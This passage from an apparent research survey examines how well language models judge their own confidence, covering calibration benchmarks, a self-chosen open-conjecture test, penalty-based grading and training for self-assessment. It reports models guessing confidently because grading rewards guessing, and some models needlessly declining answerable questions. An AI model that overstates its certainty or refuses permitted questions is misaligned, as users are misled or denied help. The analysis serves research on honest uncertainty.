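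Some of the measured calibration error comes from faulty questions. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, corrected many questions and answer keys, and tested seven models on both versions. Calibration error fell by 7 to 10 points for every model, including from 45 to 36 for GPT-5.2 and from 40 to 32 for Claude Opus 4.6. On the corrected questions alone, GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28. Another 689 questions remained uncertain after the review, so bad answer keys may account for some of the remaining error.

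Calibration error also doesn't measure how often a model makes things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that a model could make up every answer and still have a calibration error of 0 if it gave each one 0% confidence.

### Size, reasoning and newer models

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, compared the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 four-option questions that they kept private. The questions covered spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from famous books, and facts that hardly anyone could know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

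Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, where lower is better. Within each generation, larger models did better than smaller ones. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.1875 from guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time.

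The larger models scored better partly because they got more questions right. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 82.7% right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence for every answer, its score would have been 0.143. Its actual score was better than that, so its stated confidence gave some information about which answers were wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so overconfidence isn't inevitable in a chat model.

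In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the larger chat model of each pair had better calibrated token probabilities, but Qwen3 30B's stated percentages were slightly worse calibrated than Qwen3 4B's. Nakkiran and colleagues found that size made little difference to calibration among base models, and that even those with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated.

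There is less evidence on open-ended questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), which studies the confidence that reasoning models state, uses only one open-ended test, a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Han and colleagues note that Wei and colleagues (2024) found, also on SimpleQA, that sampling a model's answer repeatedly and checking how often the answers agree gives better calibrated confidence than asking the model for a number. But Han and colleagues say this takes 100 times the computing power, and agreement is not a reliable measure of confidence when a question has many right answers.

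*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports results for newer models that answer questions as agents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%, so its confidence ratings are of little use to a reader. In one condition, 123 answers in that range had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% of them were right. The confidence of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 varied more, and it was close to calibrated in the same condition, though mildly overconfident in another.

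Some of the most dramatic figures should be treated with caution. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tests models' forecasts of real events. One table shows that GPT-5.2 was right on only 33.7% of the 104 forecasts in which it had at least 90% confidence, and Claude Opus 4.5 on 70% of its 20 such forecasts. But the paper also states that models were wrong on 15% to 32% of forecasts at that confidence level, which contradicts the 66.3% error rate that the table implies for GPT-5.2.

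### One hundred conjectures

A much harder test is to ask a model whether it can solve a problem that nobody has solved. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics.

They asked the model to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two focused sessions. Half had to be little known and half moderately well known. On August 12, 2026, the model completed the list and gave each conjecture a probability of success. It then worked on them until September 1, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. Its solutions also had to pass Lean, a program that checks proofs, but some of the proofs assume geometric facts that Lean's library doesn't yet cover.

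The researchers excluded 13 conjectures. Eight were no longer open when the model gave its probabilities, three weren't clear true-or-false questions, and two had a missing condition that made them easy to answer but beside the point. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%, while its average stated probability was 61.7%.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
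| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between the model's average confidence and its average accuracy, because the model was overconfident in every confidence band. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% for every conjecture.

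The probabilities were still of some use in choosing which conjectures to try. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave a probability of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. But with only nine successes, the margin of error on the AUROC is roughly ±0.2, so the true value could be close to chance. The successes also weren't all independent, since one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three.

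Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often mistook a plausible way to simplify a problem for a full proof. The conjecture to which it gave 90% reduced to a set of inequalities that the model couldn't prove.

### What happens when the model picks the problems

The model chose its own problems, and this affects what the 51-point gap means. Suppose a model considers 1,000 open problems and has a 10% chance of solving each. It gives 900 of them a probability of 5% and, by mistake, gives the other 100 a probability of 55%. Its average is exactly right:

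(900 × 5% + 100 × 55%) / 1,000 = 10%

If the researchers ask only for problems that the model gives itself more than a 50% chance of solving, they get the 100 on which it overestimated its chances. The model will solve about 10 of them and look overconfident by 45 points. The study therefore can't show how overconfident the model would be about open conjectures in general.

The result still counts against the model's calibration. A perfectly calibrated model that chose problems this way would have solved about 62% of them, because a calibrated model stays calibrated when problems are selected by its stated confidence. Humanity's Last Exam instead selected questions by whether models got them wrong, which can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated.

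The request for exactly 100 conjectures may have inflated the stated probabilities. If the model could find only 30 problems that it had a good chance of solving, it could complete the list only by overstating its chances on the other 70. Nearly half of the 87 conjectures have a stated probability between 50% and 59%, as one would expect if the model added weaker candidates to reach 100. A better test would have experts choose the problems and let the model give any probability from 0% to 100%. This would also give a fairer AUROC, because it would include hopeless problems, which are the easiest to identify as unsolvable for the model.

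The request was itself a semi-open-ended question, and the model made familiar mistakes. In its list of 100 entries, it described five already settled conjectures as open and misstated the intended problem in another five.

### From single answers to lists

Judging an entry on a list should be easier than predicting whether an attempt to prove a conjecture will succeed. The model only has to check the entry against what it knows, while a proof depends on weeks of work that haven't happened yet. The 51-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will judge its list of foods.

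Difficulty probably matters for both. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence averaged 98.5% on the agent questions, and the Ultra version's averaged 61.7% on the conjectures. Confidence therefore fell by 37 points while the success rate fell by 73. The 50% minimum kept confidence from falling further, but o3 showed a similar pattern without a minimum. Its average confidence was 84% on school mathematics and 55% on Humanity's Last Exam, while its accuracy fell from 97% to 20%. If confidence also falls more slowly than accuracy along a list, a model will be more overconfident about the last entries than about the first. Testing this requires the model's confidence in the first entries as well as the last, which Wen and colleagues didn't collect.

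None of the 2026 studies described here had a model judge the entries on its own long list of facts, so they can't show whether GPT-4's results from 2024 hold for newer models. Results on multiple-choice questions can't show this either, because a model may recognise the right option by seeing that the other three look wrong. An open-ended answer such as "raspberries" comes with no alternatives to compare it with.

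Anyone repeating the list measurement could also test the effect of authorship with little extra work, by asking for a probability on each tail answer in both framings. For 1,300 tail answers, that takes 2,600 short queries. The fact-check, which takes the most work, is the same for both framings.

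## Whether the answer itself shows doubt

When GPT-4 judged its tail answers one at a time, it called about a third of them incorrect, although it had listed them itself. Wen and colleagues searched the lists for only one kind of warning, an apology or a similar phrase. GPT-4 said it had no more answers to give in about 7% of the questions.

They write that GPT-4 kept giving bad answers to the rest of the questions. This is slightly too harsh, because about 17% of the questions had no bad tail answers and so needed no admission. But even if all the admissions came from the other 83%, GPT-4 listed a bad tail answer without an admission on at least 76% of all questions.

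### Coding hedges entry by entry

A search for apologies finds replies in which the model stopped, but it misses doubt about a particular entry when the wording contains no keyword, as in "possibly plantains" or "some sources also include cantaloupe." It also misses lists that simply end early. The search can overcount too, since a model may write "I apologize for the confusion, here are ten more" and keep guessing. A model that stops after the last right answer may know the whole set, so stopping is not necessarily a sign of ignorance.

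To build their lists, Wen and colleagues extracted only the names of the answers, which strips away the words around them. Anyone who wants to code hedges therefore has to go back to the original replies:

1. Split each reply into entries, keep all the words attached to each one, and set aside any remark about the list as a whole.
2. Code each entry as flat ("raspberries"), doubtful ("possibly raspberries") or partial ("raspberries, which have a little vitamin A"). The partial entry expresses no doubt about the facts, but it tells the reader that the food may not meet the condition.
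3. Count general disclaimers separately. "This list may contain errors" applies to carrots as much as to raspberries, so it doesn't help anyone find the bad entry.
4. Have two people code a sample without seeing the fact-check, and measure how often they agree.
5. Compare the codes with the fact-check and with the model's own verdict in a separate query.

Suppose that 40 of 100 tail entries are wrong, and that the model hedges 10 of the wrong entries and 3 of the 60 correct ones. A hedged entry is then wrong 77% of the time, so a hedge is a useful warning. But 30 of the 87 entries without a hedge are also wrong, or 34%, which is not much better than the 40% for the whole tail.

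The last comparison in the list finds entries that a model gives without warning but rejects when asked about them. GPT-4 could have many of these, because it failed to endorse 40% of its own tail answers and the keyword search can't show how many of those it had hedged.

### Wording, confidence and the reader

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) compares how decisively a model words an answer with how often its repeated answers agree. A model that gives two conflicting answers equally often should hedge, and the measure penalises both too much hedging and too little. The models tested answered nearly everything decisively. When told to express doubt, they hedged in ways that had little to do with how consistent their answers were.

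Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested more models and prompts in *MetaFaith* and found much the same. Standard prompts for expressing uncertainty helped only slightly, and some methods that calibrate a model against the facts made its wording less faithful to its own confidence. Their own prompts, based on human metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking), raised faithfulness by 61% in the best case, and human judges preferred the new answers to the originals 83% of the time.

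Applying either study to lists requires care, because a model that names a different Australian animal each time without hedging would appear to be hiding doubts. For lists, the model's separate judgment of each entry is a better standard.

Wording that reflects a model's confidence is only useful if readers respond to it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its standard explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people's estimates moved closer to that confidence, and people got better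 at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions, so they don't test whether someone reading a list trusts raspberries more because 45 mostly sensible foods come before them. Rewording also can't make up for poor self-assessment. If a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, wording that reflects that confidence will make the reader sure of it too.

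### How grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They say such guesses persist because most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of two models with the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will rank higher. Of the ten popular tests they looked at, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth could give some. Web search doesn't remove the incentive, because a model whose search fails still has a higher expected score if it guesses.

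The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of the guessing in finished models comes from developers' pursuit of test scores. The evidence for this link is theory and the survey of tests. The researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules to see what changed. The reward models described earlier, which score confident replies higher, could also cause the guessing.

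The proposed solution is to state a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and to penalise wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The paper prints 2, which doesn't fit its formula.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 60% sure loses 0.6 on average, and at exactly 75%, answering and not answering have the same average score. A threshold of 0 is the same as ordinary grading.

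If the threshold is in the instructions, researchers can test one model at several thresholds and check whether it abstains more as the penalty rises. The model doesn't need to state a percentage, because its choices show how sure it is.

### Each entry as a separate bet

When the answer is a list, the model makes this choice for each entry. The list's expected score is the sum of its entries' expected scores, even when entries tend to be right or wrong together, so the model can decide on each one separately. It should keep adding foods as long as the next one's chance of being right is above the threshold.

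The table compares listing all of GPT-4's tail answers with listing only those that GPT-4 endorsed in a separate query. The figures come from Wen and colleagues, and unverifiable answers count as wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong entry | Threshold | Points per 100 tail answers, all listed | Points per 100 tail answers, only endorsed ones listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 59.9 | 47.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 19.7 | 35.7 |
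| 3 | 0.75 | −60.6 | 11.5 |

Without a penalty for wrong entries, GPT-4 scores best by listing everything, which is what it did. With a penalty of 3, the tail of its list loses about 8 points per question. Keeping only the tail entries that GPT-4 itself endorsed would have turned that loss into a small gain. About 30% of the unendorsed entries were correct, so leaving them out raises the score whenever the penalty exceeds 0.43.

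Whether a list counts as wrong depends heavily on the grading rule. In their theory, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues count a long response as an error if it contains even one falsehood, though they add that it would be natural to consider the number of errors. Under the strict rule, a list of 52 foods would almost always fail, and the safest reply would be to name a single food, such as carrots.

But people who ask for a list usually want a complete one. A cook who will look up each food anyway loses little from a wrong entry and may gain a lot from a correct but unfamiliar one. Leaving out the entries that GPT-4 didn't endorse would have removed a fifth of the correct tail answers from that cook's list.

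The scoring rule can take this into account. If a wrong entry costs *k* points and leaving out a right one costs *m* points, the model should list an entry when:

p > k / (1 + m + k)

With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong entry and none for omissions, the threshold is 3/4. If each omission carries a penalty of 2 points, the threshold falls to 1/2. The right threshold therefore depends on what the list is for, which a model usually has to guess from the question.

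A model can avoid much of this conflict by listing the foods it is sure of first and the doubtful ones under a separate heading. The cook then gets the longer list, and someone on a strict diet can ignore the second part. This only works if the model sorts the foods reasonably well, as GPT-4's verdicts would have done.

### What happens when tests penalise errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs the best-known benchmark of this kind, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software, each with one short answer, and models must answer without web search. The prompt, quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026), tells models that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it doesn't state the penalty. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage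 of wrong ones, so the implied threshold for answering is 50% confidence.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 at its high setting got more questions right (39%, compared with 36% for Claude 4.1 Opus), but it scored about −10 because it got about 49% wrong.

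On the original questions, the top score rose to 33 in an edition that included GPT-5.5, then to 44 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Much of the progress seems to come from greater knowledge. In the September edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 got 67% right and scored 43, which means it was wrong on about 24% and abstained or was only partly right on about 9%. That last share is slightly lower than the 12% for GPT-5 at launch, so Claude Fable 5.1 gave fewer wrong answers because it gave more right ones, and it was no more inclined to abstain.

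Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) has since removed questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Carbon makes far fewer errors. The first three rows of the table follow from the published scores and rates, and the others show the score recalculated with different penalties.

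| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

The order changes at a penalty of about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of 35%. Someone who can easily check the answers might prefer Fable 5.1, and someone who can't should prefer Carbon. The last row is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have declined more questions if the prompt had announced a penalty of 3.

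The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get fully right, so it doesn't show how often the answers a model gives are wrong. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a low rate of 26% at launch, but it got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, so more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. In the September edition, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. To get that rate, it must have declined or only partly answered almost every question it didn't get fully right.

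Other benchmarks also show that models with equal knowledge can differ widely in how often they guess. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama made things up in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, almost entirely because Llama declined to answer more often. Models can also be too cautious. GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions.

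*Know2Guess* (2026) tests models on questions they should answer and questions they should decline, to distinguish useful abstention from needless abstention. Qwen3-8B declined all the questions it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Mistral Small 3.2 declined 94% of the questions it should have declined and only 3.6% of those it should have answered, so a model can learn to decline without often doing so needlessly. But Mistral's accuracy on the questions it should have answered was only 44%, so it was evidently much worse at detecting gaps in its knowledge than at detecting questions it was supposed to decline.

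### Checking again and searching selectively

A user can act on a model's uncertainty without retraining it. The simplest way is to ask the model about each tail entry in a new query, preferably one that doesn't present the entry as the model's own answer.

Wen and colleagues suggest using such doubts to decide when to search for outside information, which would also avoid giving the model irrelevant pages. The table shows estimates of how this would have changed GPT-4's results. The last two rows are best cases because they assume that searching always leads to the same verdict as the fact-check.

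| Treatment of 100 tail answers | Correct entries kept | Unqualified entries kept | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 60 | 40 | None |
| Ask again and delete what GPT-4 doesn't endorse | 48 | 12 | 100 short queries |
| Ask again and search only for what it doesn't endorse | 60 | 12 | 100 short queries and 40 searches |
| Search for every entry | 60 | 0 | 100 searches |

For a typical tail of 13 entries, selective searching takes about five searches. It helps mainly by keeping the correct entries that GPT-4 doubted. It can't catch the 12 unqualified entries that GPT-4 endorsed, since nothing prompts a search for them. Searching for every entry is better if searches cost little more than queries, and for a question about a medical diet it would be worth the extra cost even if they didn't.

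These figures come from one model in 2024, and the prompt for its verdicts included worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Simply asking "Is this right?" could produce less accurate verdicts.

### Training a model to assess itself

Developers can also reward good self-assessment during training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced RLCR, which stands for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence, *q*, and receives:

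reward = y − (q − y)²

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second term is the Brier score for one answer. If the answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36 for stating 60% confidence and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for stating 100%. The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability *p* that the answer is right. That maximum is p², so it also rises with accuracy. A model can't do well by giving nonsense with 0% confidence, because its reward would be 0.

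The researchers report much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. In principle, this kind of confidence suits lists fairly well, because a model could attach a number to each entry.

Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, looked more closely at whether such training damages the abilities the model is supposed to assess. They used six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before answering, each model had to choose whether to solve a problem itself or pass it to a stronger system.

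To create the training labels, the researchers sampled five answers to each problem. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one answer was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were, because a guess is more likely to be right on multiple choice. They then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example outputs, which were either the label alone or an explanation followed by the label. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own explanation and decision, and gets +1 if the decision matches the label and −1 if it doesn't.

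After training, the researchers sampled new answers and judged each model against its current ability. This was essential because a model could learn the old labels perfectly but forget how to solve the problems, which would make its "I can solve this" false.

That is roughly what happened to the models trained on bare labels, which kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science. Models trained on explanations kept 83% to 91%. With reinforcement learning, performance stayed at about 100% in both subjects. The set of solvable problems also hardly changed, with an average of 4.5% of the labels flipping, compared with the 5.4% that the researchers would expect from resampling alone.

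Supervised training doesn't have to do such damage. A lighter version that adjusts only a small number of added parameters kept 99% or more of the mathematics performance in the two smallest Qwen3 models. But it produced worse decisions, scoring 0.73 and 0.62, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 for reinforcement learning. (The score is the average F1 for the two decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1.)

Reinforcement learning raised the decision scores of all six models in both subjects. The gains were smaller in science, where the trained models reached only 0.57 to 0.69. For Qwen3-14B in science, both kinds of training on explanations did slightly better than reinforcement learning.

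The skill carried over at least partly to new subjects. Qwen3-4B scored 0.41 on decisions about 722 programming problems before training, 0.57 after training on mathematics alone and 0.63 after training on science alone. Its programming ability didn't change. The two models in this test chose to attempt 83% to 92% of the problems, although a single attempt succeeded on only 57% to 68%, so they may still have been too willing to try.

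The models also learned something about their own abilities, in addition to which problems are hard. On the programming problems, their decisions tracked their own success rates more closely than an unrelated model's success rates. The correlations were modest, at 0.22 to 0.32 after controlling for the other model's results.

The decisions helped determine which problems a small model should pass to a larger one. Qwen3-1.7B alone got 60% of a set of mathematics problems right. When it passed the problems it was unsure about to a much larger model, the pair got 73% right, compared with 65% when it passed the same number at random. The larger model alone got 86%.

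Anyone without access to a model's parameters can get much of this benefit by sampling several answers and checking how well they agree. For Qwen3-4B in mathematics, agreement among five answers gave a decision score of 0.78, compared with 0.80 for the trained model. Training mainly saves computation, because the trained model needs only about 150 tokens to decide, instead of writing five solutions first.

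This advantage could be larger for semi-open-ended questions, because agreement works badly when many answers are right. But Yang and colleagues trained models to judge whole problems before answering, which doesn't suit lists. For lists, the model would have to be trained on one claim at a time, such as whether raspberries meet the condition. The labels would have to come from the fact-check, and any errors in it would affect what the model learns about its own limits.
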